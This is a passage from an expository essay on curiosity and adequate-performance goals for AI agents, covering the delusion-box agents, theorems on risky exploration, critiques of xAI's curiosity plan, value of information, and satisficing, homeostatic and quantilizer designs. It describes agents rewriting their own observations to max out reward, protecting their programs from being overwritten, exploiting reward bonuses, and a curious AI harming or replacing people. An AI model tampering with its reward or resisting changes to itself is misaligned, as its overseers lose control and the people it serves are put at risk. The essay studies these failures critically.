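Information gain avoids most of these faults if the agent's hypotheses are about how the world works. Once the agent understands shuffling, it learns nothing more from a shuffled pack of cards, and if it burns an object it hasn't studied, it loses a chance to learn. It also has no reason to forget, since by its present beliefs relearning would only return it to what it already knows. But forgetting can increase its total reward if each step's gain is measured against what it remembers at the time. With 1,024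 equally likely hypotheses, such an agent could gain 10 bits by identifying the true one, erase its memory, and gain another 10 bits by identifying it again.

### An agent that can rewrite its own observations

An agent can also change the utility it receives by tampering with its senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four idealised agents that can do this. All four plan and form beliefs much as AIXI does, and they differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

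The option is a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent writes a program for the box, and the program turns the world's output into the agent's observations. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau use it to represent any short circuit that a capable agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

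| Agent | What it counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 and goes on watching the world |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, once only, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Produces a sequence it can predict, and stops seeing the world |
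| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses it will have ruled out by a set time ahead | Has little use for it |

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. If it assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ without it, using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 67% when r̄ is 0.5 and 91% when r̄ is 0.9.

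The goal-seeking agent has a sufficiency-driven goal, since it can succeed only once and gets nothing for doing more. This doesn't stop it from using the box, because its goal is a condition on what it observes and the box can meet that condition. The prediction-seeking agent has the dark-room problem in an extreme form, because it can make a dark room instead of having to find one.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total probability it originally gave to the environments that still fit its history h. To do well, it has to make observations that rule environments out. The box's output can rule out at most the environments without a box, because the agent wrote the program and can work out what will appear. Suppose the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, 64 of which contain a box. The output can at most narrow these to the 64, which is worth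 4 bits. Observing the world might narrow them to one, which is worth 10 bits.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. It also objects that the knowledge seeker's utility is too specialised to be a general cure for self-delusion in agents that people build for other purposes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says the result holds only if the box cannot generate random observations. This condition matters because Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is a version of the entropy-seeking agent, so a box with a source of true randomness would attract it as much as a noisy television would. The later information-seeking agent should not be attracted to such a box.

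Ring and Orseau then put each agent's program inside the world, where events can overwrite it. For comparison, they add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program intact. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves exactly like the survival agent. It can give itself the maximum reward as long as its program is intact, so it only has to protect that program.

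The knowledge seeker also has reason to protect its program, because a damaged agent can't choose informative experiments. But it values survival only as a means to knowledge, and staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything. If the survival agent suspects that some action would delete its program, it may stop exploring permanently and so never find out whether the danger has passed. The knowledge seeker has to weigh such dangers against what it could learn. In Ring and Orseau's view, this makes it somewhat timid but doesn't make survival its only concern.

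They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because only it behaves as its designers intended. That is an advantage only if the designers' intentions are good for everyone else. An agent inside a delusion box has little reason to disturb the world except to protect itself, but a knowledge seeker has reason to experiment on the real world, where its experiments can affect other people.

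### The theorem that curiosity kills

Experiments can also harm the agent. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption and ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to guarantee good performance in the long run.

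The guarantee is strong asymptotic optimality, which means that in every computable environment, the expected future reward of the agent's policy approaches that of the best possible policy, with probability 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and discounted values are scaled to the same range. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any policy could from there.

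The theorem also assumes that, in the real environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Without it, an agent might reach a position where it could not do better, and stop exploring.

These two conditions imply that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pulled a red lever three times and nothing happened. In a second possible world, identical to the real one so far, the fourth pull brings maximal reward forever. That world is computable, so the guarantee covers it. If the agent never pulled the lever again, it would fall short of the best policy forever in the second world, which would break the guarantee. Because the agent can't tell which world it is in, it must eventually pull a fourth time. The same argument applies to every later pull, and to any computable course of action of finite length, as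 long as the situation in which the agent could start it keeps recurring.

Suppose one such course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The probability that the agent survives n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500, and approaches zero as n grows. The agent has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the opportunity stops recurring.

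By the theorem, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that, after some time, the agent never again gets a recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They admit that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot would have to lose many ordinary abilities before becoming unable to self-destruct.

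The proof also applies to events other than harm to the agent. For example, the agent burning down the laboratory and the agent curing malaria are events that each either happen or become permanently unreachable.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

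The theorem gives no time limit, so an event could take longer to happen than any real machine will last. It applies to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. An agent that starts out certain that levers do not lead to heaven on the fourth pull has no need to check. For agents that only become optimal on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

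The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent of the same kind, which has two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The other gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 per step after that, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so it stops. It might be missing twice its present reward forever, but it judges the chance too small to justify another test. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep testing.

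One proposed remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, as the agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness* does. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and its safety while exploring depends on how safely the mentor explores.

### Why an information seeker can avoid traps

The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because it would learn nothing more inside one. BayesExp and a relative called Inq explore in the same way, and the theorem shows that they are doomed, but they have a different aim. They seek outside reward, and use bursts of information-seeking to make sure that they eventually do well in every environment. The information seeker has no such guarantee about reward, so its avoidance of traps doesn't contradict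 the theorem.

Suppose an agent has 10 bits left to learn. It can learn nine of them safely, and the tenth only by pulling a lever that has a 50% chance of trapping it. If it pulls the lever first, it expects to gain 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5 bits. If it leaves the lever until last, it gains all 10. The agent therefore has a good reason to avoid the lever while it has anything else to learn. Once it has learned everything else, it loses nothing by pulling the lever, though a person with other goals would still refuse.

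This also suggests how BayesExp comes to harm. As it runs out of things it can learn safely, more and more of what it could still learn lies in actions it has avoided, and its falling threshold for exploration eventually makes it test them. Another limit of the information seeker's caution is that it protects only against traps that the agent's beliefs give it some reason to expect.

Orseau proved that the original knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under certain ways of weighing the future. But it is optimal at its own goal of exploring its world. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about agents that become optimal at collecting rewards, so it does not apply directly to this agent.

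### Would a curious AI keep people around?

The idea that an AI should seek knowledge above all else became a company's safety plan in July 2023, when Elon Musk launched xAI. He said that he would make its models "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported, and that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". The argument needs four premises:

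1. A developer can build a superintelligent AI whose overriding aim is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a world with people in it more interesting than one without.
3. It would therefore preserve humanity.
4. Being an object of its interest would be good for people.

According to CMSWire, Musk supported the second premise by saying that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids put together are probably less interesting than humanity. He had argued for the third by analogy in April 2023, when he was still calling the project TruthGPT. According to The Decoder (2023), he argued that people respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them, and that an AI interested in the universe would treat people the same way.

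The second premise is plausible on most measures of information. A city is harder to predict than a crater and offers far more to learn about. But the third doesn't follow, because the AI could use the matter and energy that people use for anything else that would teach it something. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

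An agent can also have reason to move on from a subject. Suppose people supply 1,000 units of new knowledge in the first year and 10% less each year after that, while another use of the same resources would supply a steady 100 units a year. People supply more each year for 22 years, and then the agent has reason to switch.

Scott Alexander made a similar objection within days of the launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. He suggests that a curious AI might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, or decide after a thousand years that intelligent lizards would be more interesting to study.

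The fourth premise looks even weaker. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that, judging by fiction, people are more curious about conflict than harmony, so an AI with human tastes might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope. The chimpanzee analogy has the same weakness. People have kept chimpanzees in laboratories as well as in nature reserves, and those who protect them usually care about more than learning from them.

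As for the first premise, "curiosity" is too vague to specify a goal. Alexander imagines training an AI by rewarding whatever looks curious, and lists some goals that would fit the training equally well. If the AI wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, much as the robot could burn the objects. If it is curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because each new life would add to what it doesn't know. And if it seeks complexity in the technical sense, it would prefer random noise to people. The exact information-seeking agent would not make that last mistake, but nobody can build it, and approximations of it often make the mistake.

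A designer might instead aim for human-like curiosity. *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that this is as hard as giving an AI human values, because human curiosity depends on which truths people care about. A child may love dinosaurs and be bored by history homework, and most people would rather hear gossip about their friends than learn how many valence electrons carbon has.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot, Grok, as evidence that developers can't install exact desires. After xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that an instruction about truthfulness can go badly wrong, but it is only weak evidence about a truly curious superintelligence, since Grok was answering users under a written instruction.

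Musk's position has some merit. He presented curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into an AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained towards a moral ideal might flip to its opposite. Alexander sympathises with the first concern but finds little evidence for the second. He adds that if goals did flip so easily, a maximally curious AI could turn into one that loves boring things and sterilises the Earth.

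The formal results offer a better defence. An agent that seeks information has reason not to destroy an irreplaceable source until it has learned what it can from it, just as it leaves a dangerous lever until last. A society that keeps inventing things may go on raising questions for a very long time. This would be a strong reason to spare such a society if the agent couldn't answer the same questions with fewer resources by using a simulation or a captive population. Even then, the agent would be protecting people as a source of data, and it could still treat them badly.

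Alexander advised building an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop. If curiosity were the AI's fixed goal, its maker could not change that goal later. This is more pressing now that Musk no longer expects people to stay in charge. In August 2026 he told employees of Cursor, a coding company he had bought, that people will eventually be unable to control AI. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială”*, reports that he concluded his own company should build the technology before its rivals do.

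In another interview that year he brought up chimpanzees again, saying it is hard to imagine one in charge. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Elon Musk* notes that he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. In his critical commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Musk does not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that is right, Musk has changed what the plan has to achieve. The original argument was that a curious AI would keep people around, but a future full of conscious machines could now satisfy him without any people.

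## Whether a system that learns well needs curiosity as a goal

A curious agent values knowledge for its own sake. An agent can also seek knowledge because it helps it achieve other goals, and if that motive is strong enough, a designer could leave curiosity out and still have a good learner.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. For a decision maker who is neutral about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual measure as the expected gain in money. If the agent will learn x before it chooses an action a, and U is the payoff, then

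VOI = E_x[max_a E(U | a, x)] − max_a E(U | a).

The first term is what the agent expects if it chooses after seeing x, and the second is what it expects if it chooses now.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 10, and option B is equally likely to give 0 or 16. B's average reward is 8, so without more information the agent takes A. A perfect test of B would let the agent take B when it gives 16 and A otherwise. Its average reward would then be 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13, so the test is worth 13 − 10 = 3.

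If the test costs 4, an agent that values information only for its use refuses it, because 13 − 4 is less than 10. An agent that also values the one bit of uncertainty the test resolves, at v for its own sake, expects 9 + v from buying the test. It therefore buys the test if v is more than 1, and ends up with less money on average. If the test cost more than 5 and v were more than 2, this agent would skip the test and take B, the worse bet, just to find out what B pays.

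The value of a test can differ greatly from the amount of information it supplies. If B paid 0 or 8, the test would still supply one bit but would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A whatever the result. In the original example, a test that is right 75% of the time supplies 0.19 bits and is worth 1. A test that is right 60% of the time supplies 0.03 bits and is worth nothing, because B is worth only 9.6 even after a good result. Andrew Vazsonyi made the general point with his own example in 1979, as *Information Systems in Management Science* recounts.

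An agent can also get information by trying things. Suppose it faces the same choice twice, with no test for sale, and B pays the same amount both times. Taking A twice earns 20. Taking B first earns 8 on average and shows the agent all there is to find out. It can then take whichever option pays more, which earns 13 on average, for a total of 21. An agent that cares only about its total payoff will therefore try B first. It would not do so if it faced the choice only once, forgot the result, or cared only about the present round.

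### Doing the work of curiosity by calculation

Nate Soares (2023), in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, argues that people confuse several meanings of "curiosity". Humans enjoy curiosity for its own sake, they have an evolved drive to investigate, and investigating helps them understand the world. An effective AI probably needs to investigate too, for example by studying what surprises it until it has an explanation. But that doesn't mean it will have the same drive or value discovery as an end. Soares compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to avoid trucks whether or not it fears death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it.

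Yudkowsky and Soares's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the online supplement to their book, disputes the claim that a superintelligence without curiosity would have to give itself some or never learn anything. They call this a false dilemma because an agent can estimate the value of information instead of relying on curiosity.

One argument for having curiosity as a goal is that nobody can calculate the value of an unforeseen discovery. A person might dig at an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even human curiosity is selective. People investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but don't wonder each morning why their hands are still attached. A different kind of mind could study past discoveries to learn which oddities tend to be worth investigating, then adopt a policy of always checking squawks, and checking odd dirt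 when that takes little effort. It could also revise this policy faster than evolution revises human instincts, which still lead many students to find the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the mathematics is more useful.

They also argue that such a mind would have no reason to add the feeling. People open car doors to drive places. A drug that made opening the door delightful wouldn't help them get there, and might leave them opening and closing it without ever getting in. The agent that spends 4 on a test worth 3 has a milder form of the same problem.

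The argument that a capable mind could do without curiosity is sound, since it requires only that some other method can do what curiosity does. Yudkowsky and Soares's further suggestion, that an AI which starts out curious might replace its curiosity with a calculation, is less convincing. They hold that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that values discovery as an end should refuse to stop valuing it. An AI would have reason to drop its curiosity only if that curiosity were a habit that served its other goals badly. Yudkowsky and Soares do call pure calculation only the most likely outcome, not a guaranteed one.

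### Learners too weak to do the calculation

A commenter under Soares's post grants that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks, "how do you get there?" Calculating the value of information requires a probability for every possible answer and a payoff for every action that could follow it. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls applying the definition to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Twenty yes-or-no tests have over a million possible combinations of results, and a system that has just begun to learn has no reliable probabilities for any of them.

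Learning is even harder when rewards are rare. Suppose a lock has four buttons, opens after ten correct presses in a row, and resets after a wrong one. An agent that presses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, its reward is always zero, so it has nothing to learn from. If a lamp lights after each correct press, an agent with a bonus for reaching new states can find the sequence one press at a time, within 31 attempts if it never repeats a mistake. An agent without the bonus could do equally well if it already understood locks and wanted what was inside, but a beginner doesn't have that knowledge.

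In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) found that a curiosity reward was crucial in three-dimensional navigation tasks with sparse rewards. Burda and colleagues later found much the same in their nine-room maze. A system has less need for curiosity when the outside task gives frequent feedback. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as highly effective with dense rewards.

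Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit of a drive depends on an agent's limits. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, and a new worm appears elsewhere each time it eats one. The designer cares only about worms eaten, but can also reward the bird for actions it hasn't taken recently. In one experiment the bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped greatly at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would have. At a depth of eight, the bird could plan a path to any worm, and the extra reward gave no benefit.

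In another experiment the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see a worm until it reached it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for worms and for actions not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where a worm could still be | 115.3 |

The best mixture put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on worms. The last agent did better without any such reward, because it remembered which places it had already searched and planned accordingly.

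Some useful drives are not forms of curiosity. When Sorg and colleagues added a dark room that the bird's model could not represent properly, the best reward mainly penalised prediction errors, so the bird learned to go around the room. They conjecture that the benefit of such rewards shrinks as designers relax an agent's limits, but have not proved it.

This suggests building in a drive early in training and removing it once the system is competent. Without curiosity, the system might then fail to notice when circumstances change. But AlphaZero learned when to protect its queen from the results of games alone, with no innate drive to protect it, which suggests that a competent system could learn to notice changes without having curiosity as a goal. The analogy is weaker for a beginner, because even a poor chess player gets a result from every game, whereas someone pressing buttons on the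 lock gets no such regular feedback. A system that stays limited may also need its drive permanently, as Sorg and colleagues' birds show.

### Exploration from reward alone

Gwern Branwen replied under Soares's post that training on reward can produce curious behaviour wherever that behaviour increases reward. In the essay version, *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he lists the conditions: a world with some novelty but not too much, an ability to use what one learns, a life long enough to make exploring worthwhile, and a memory. If any of these is missing, curiosity isn't useful and does not emerge.

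In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested a similar idea by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose among three slot machines, with its winnings as the only reward. The odds stayed fixed for a block of rounds and then changed. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the odds scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when blocks averaged 30 rounds. Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by acting on random but plausible guesses about the odds, scored 0.61.

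The model's score fell to 0.04 when the blocks lasted one round on average, and to −0.05 when its memory was too short. Neither score is distinguishable from random play. The same two changes removed the benefit in a small maze with holes in the ice. Under these conditions, the agent choosing between A and B has no reason to try B.

Rentschler and Roberts expected that exploration would also require the model to give weight to later rounds, but removing that weight made no appreciable difference with the slot machines. In the maze, it lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. They tentatively suggest that the model's estimates vary almost randomly when it has little experience, so it tries different machines without planning to learn from them.

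The model's training data came from uniformly random actions, so the designers had already supplied the first round of exploration. Random actions find the rewards often enough in a small problem, but would hardly ever open the ten-press lock. The experiment shows that a trained agent can explore without a curiosity reward, but not how an untrained agent could gather its first useful experience in a large world with rare rewards.

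Branwen points out that AI systems can get that experience in other ways, by learning from human data, practising in simulation, and pooling what many copies have learned. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could start with a trained network. Language models are first trained on a vast record of what curious people found out, which may help explain why the curiosity bonus that Dai and colleagues tried added so little to ordinary training. The case for built-in curiosity is therefore strongest for a system that starts from nothing and rarely receives a reward.

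### Removing the drive without removing the learning

A designer who needs curiosity only at the start can phase out the curiosity bonus during training, as Dai and colleagues did. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus changes the task and may bias the agent away from the best policy. Burda and colleagues cite evidence that agents learn a new task much faster after training on intrinsic reward alone, which supports using curiosity as a temporary aid.

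The system may stay curious even after the bonus for curiosity is phased out. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop lasting desires of its own about information. A designer would have to check whether the system still puts more effort into gathering information than the task justifies.

Even a system with neither curiosity as a goal nor a disposition to be curious has reason to learn if learning serves its other goals, and how much reason depends on those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that isn't curious and wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying recipes, because the information helps it find the best one, then stop exploring and make that one forever.

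A goal of adequate performance gives reason to learn only while learning helps to meet it. Suppose the agent can also take option C, which pays 16 when B pays 0, and 0 when B pays 16. The test now shows which option pays 16. Its worth depends on the agent's goal:

| What the agent wants | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|
| As much money as possible | 6 |
| As much money as possible, plus the bit itself, valued at 1.5 | 7.5 |
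| At least 12 after paying for the test | 4 |
| At least 10 after paying for the test | Nothing needed; A already pays 10 |

If the target is 12, the agent has an even chance of meeting it without the test and is certain to meet it with the test, so it has a strong reason to learn even though it isn't curious. Once it knows which option pays 16, more information about the options can't help it meet the target. If the target is 10, it can take A without learning anything about B or C.

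## How to specify a goal of adequate performance

A target such as "at least 10" leaves an agent without clear instructions when results are uncertain. Option B in the last example yields 0 or 16 with equal probability, so it meets a target of 8 on average but fails half the time if every result has to reach 8. The designer also has to decide whether overshooting matters and how the agent should choose among several adequate options. Researchers have proposed at least four designs that settle these questions: a threshold, a set point, a random choice among good actions, and an average to aim at.

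### Settling for the first good option

The simplest rule is to try options in turn and keep the first that reaches a threshold, as Simon's house seller did. Russell and Subramanian note that the best threshold can be calculated for certain problems.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, use a threshold to limit how much an agent tries to learn. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards and learns about an action only by taking it. In their first example, each of K actions has a fixed reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After t tries, the chance that the agent has found the best action is at most t/K, so with a million actions it needs half a million tries for an even chance. But if it settles for the first action with a reward of at least 1 − ε, it needs only about 1/ε tries on average, however many actions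 there are, which is 20 tries when ε is 0.05.

Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using random but plausible guesses, does badly on this problem. When there are far more actions than the agent has time to try, some untested action nearly always looks better than the best one so far. The agent keeps trying new actions and earns about 0.5 per step, as if it chose at random. Russo and Van Roy's alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, makes similar guesses but uses them to look for a satisfactory action.

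The two methods differ in discounted regret, the total reward the agent misses by not taking the best action at every step, with later losses counting for less. If γ is the discount factor and the number of actions is unlimited, Thompson sampling has a regret of 0.5/(1 − γ), while the satisficing version can keep its regret below 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 these figures are 50 and 10, and with γ = 0.9999 they are 5,000 and 100.

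The result depends on a sensible tolerance. The search takes about 1/ε tries that each lose about 0.5, and afterwards the agent loses ε/2 per step for good. Leaving aside discounting during the search, the total is about

1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − γ)),

which is smallest when ε = √(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the best tolerance is therefore about 0.1. An exact calculation gives a regret of about 9 at that tolerance, compared with about 25 at either 0.01 or 0.5. A more patient agent should be fussier: with γ = 0.9999, the best tolerance is 0.01.

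So a definite standard of "enough" guides the agent's learning, but its designer, like Simon's seller, accepts less than the optimum only because searching takes time. If searching took no time, the best tolerance would be zero.

When rewards are noisy, one try doesn't show whether an action is good enough, so the agent draws a plausible value for each action it has tried and repeats the earliest one whose drawn value is good enough. If none is, it tries a new action. The chance that it tries a new action therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to none of its tried actions being good enough, and the agent explores less as evidence builds up.

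Russo and Van Roy tested this in simulations. With 250 actions and a tolerance of 0.05, the satisficing agent's losses fell much faster in the early periods than the Thompson sampler's. In a harder test with 400 actions, each action's reward depended partly on two known features that it shared with other actions, as adverts might share a celebrity or a colour scheme. Over the first 50 periods, the satisficing agent earned an average of 1.21 per period and the Thompson sampler 0.67. A satisficing agent that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so about a quarter of the improvement did not depend on using them. These comparisons all cover early performance; on a fixed set of actions, a Thompson sampler that runs long enough finds the best one and overtakes an agent that has settled for less.

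Russo and Van Roy also prove a bound that applies to any target action and any way of learning about it:

regret ≤ shortfall/(1 − γ) + √(Γ × I/(1 − γ²)).

The shortfall is how far, on average, the target action falls below the best one. I is the information about the world that the agent needs to identify the target, and Γ measures how much reward the agent gives up per unit of that information. A looser target increases the shortfall but usually reduces I. In the first example, identifying the best of a million actions takes 19.9 bits, which grows without limit as actions are added. Identifying the first action within 0.05 of the best takes about 5.7 bits, even if there are infinitely many actions.

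The agent's total expected gain in information about its target is at most I. A curious agent's lifetime gains have a similar limit, but with a suitable target this one holds even in a world with infinitely much to learn. The agent could still discover any number of other facts, but they wouldn't help it find a satisfactory action.

Russo and Van Roy choose the target by adapting rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to calculate how few bits a recording needs at a tolerable level of distortion. They calculate how few bits of information an agent needs to make a decision that is, on average, within D of the best. In one family of problems, the reward is a weighted sum of features and the agent's beliefs about the weights follow a bell curve. For these problems, Russo and Van Roy's upper limit on the information needed rises by less than one bit per feature each time the designer halves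 D, regardless of the number of actions.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) extends the idea to a changing world. If the best advert changes every hour and takes a day to find, the agent can never use it. The designer can instead set as the target a sequence of satisfactory actions that the agent can follow while learning much less about the changes.

### Keeping a quantity at a set point

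A threshold gives no penalty for overshooting. An agent with a homeostatic goal, by contrast, loses reward if it goes too far. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the standard version as a model of animals. It revives Hull's idea of drive reduction in a form that a learning algorithm can use. Let h₁, …, h_N be the quantities the agent regulates, such as temperature and blood sugar, and let h₁*, …, h_N* be their set points. The drive is the distance from the set points, and the reward is the fall in drive:

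D(h) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after).

The exponents m and n control how steeply the drive grows. Suppose a controller heats a greenhouse that is at 12 °C and has a set point of 20 °C. If m = n = 1, the drive is the number of degrees between the temperature and the set point. Heating by 5 degrees earns 5 points and heating by 8 earns 8. Heating by 11 earns only 5 because the greenhouse ends up 3 degrees too warm, and heating by 20 loses 4.

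Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if future rewards are discounted, the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the discounted sum of deviations smallest. The reason is visible when the rewards are added up step by step:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing later deviations. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the route doesn't affect the total. A controller that lets the greenhouse freeze at 0 °C before warming it to 20 °C earns −12 and then 20. Its total is 8, the same as that of a controller that warms the greenhouse at once. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns only 6. A designer who uses this reward therefore has to discount future rewards, or the agent may pass through dangerous states on its way to a good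 one.

Other exponents make the agent more cautious. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance. An animal that is 10 units short of food then gains 75 points from 5 units of food, and one that is 20 short gains 175. If the first animal could instead take an even chance of 10 units or nothing, it would gain only 50 points on average, so it should take the certain 5. If it were also 20 units short of water, it would gain only 11.5 points from the 5 units of food. Keramati and Gutkin show that suitable exponents reproduce these patterns, which psychologists had observed in animals. The dependence on other needs is useful to a designer because it directs the agent towards whichever quantity is furthest from its target.

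A homeostatic agent can have reason to act even when it is at its set point. In an earlier experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they received the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent trained on homeostatic reward learned the same response. A goal of staying in balance can lead an agent to prepare for disturbances, and to overshoot when an expected disturbance does not come.

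Another simulation examined whether an agent has to experience extreme states to learn that they are bad. The agent started 30 units from its set point, didn't know which actions would help, and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Across 100,000 such agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Each step away brings a penalty, so the agent tends to turn back long before it reaches an extreme. This protection relies on small steps, because an agent that could jump 100 units in one action might do so before learning anything.

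The model also depends on accurate measurement. Animals estimate how food will affect their bodies from its taste, well before they digest it. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, and animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories. If such estimates are biased, maximising reward no longer keeps the body in balance.

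A bonus unrelated to the set point can do similar damage. The set point restrains the agent only if the agent gets no separate reward for the means of reaching it. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very palatable food. Their simulated animal, which started 50 units short, settled at its set point on ordinary food and above it on palatable food. In the greenhouse, suppose that the drive is the squared distance and that each degree of heating also earns 8 points. The first degree past the set point raises the drive by 1 point, and the next ones raise it by 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the controller overshoots by 4 degrees. If the controller can also cool the greenhouse, it can earn even more by repeatedly cooling and reheating the greenhouse to collect the bonus.

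Later work has mostly been about animals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine signals in the brain when animals need salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with deep learning to model eating over longer periods. These papers support the theory as an account of appetite, but provide little evidence about whether a set point would restrain a machine with more varied ways of reaching it.

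### Choosing at random among good actions

A quantilizer limits how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper. The designer supplies a utility function and a base distribution, such as the actions people would take and how often. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

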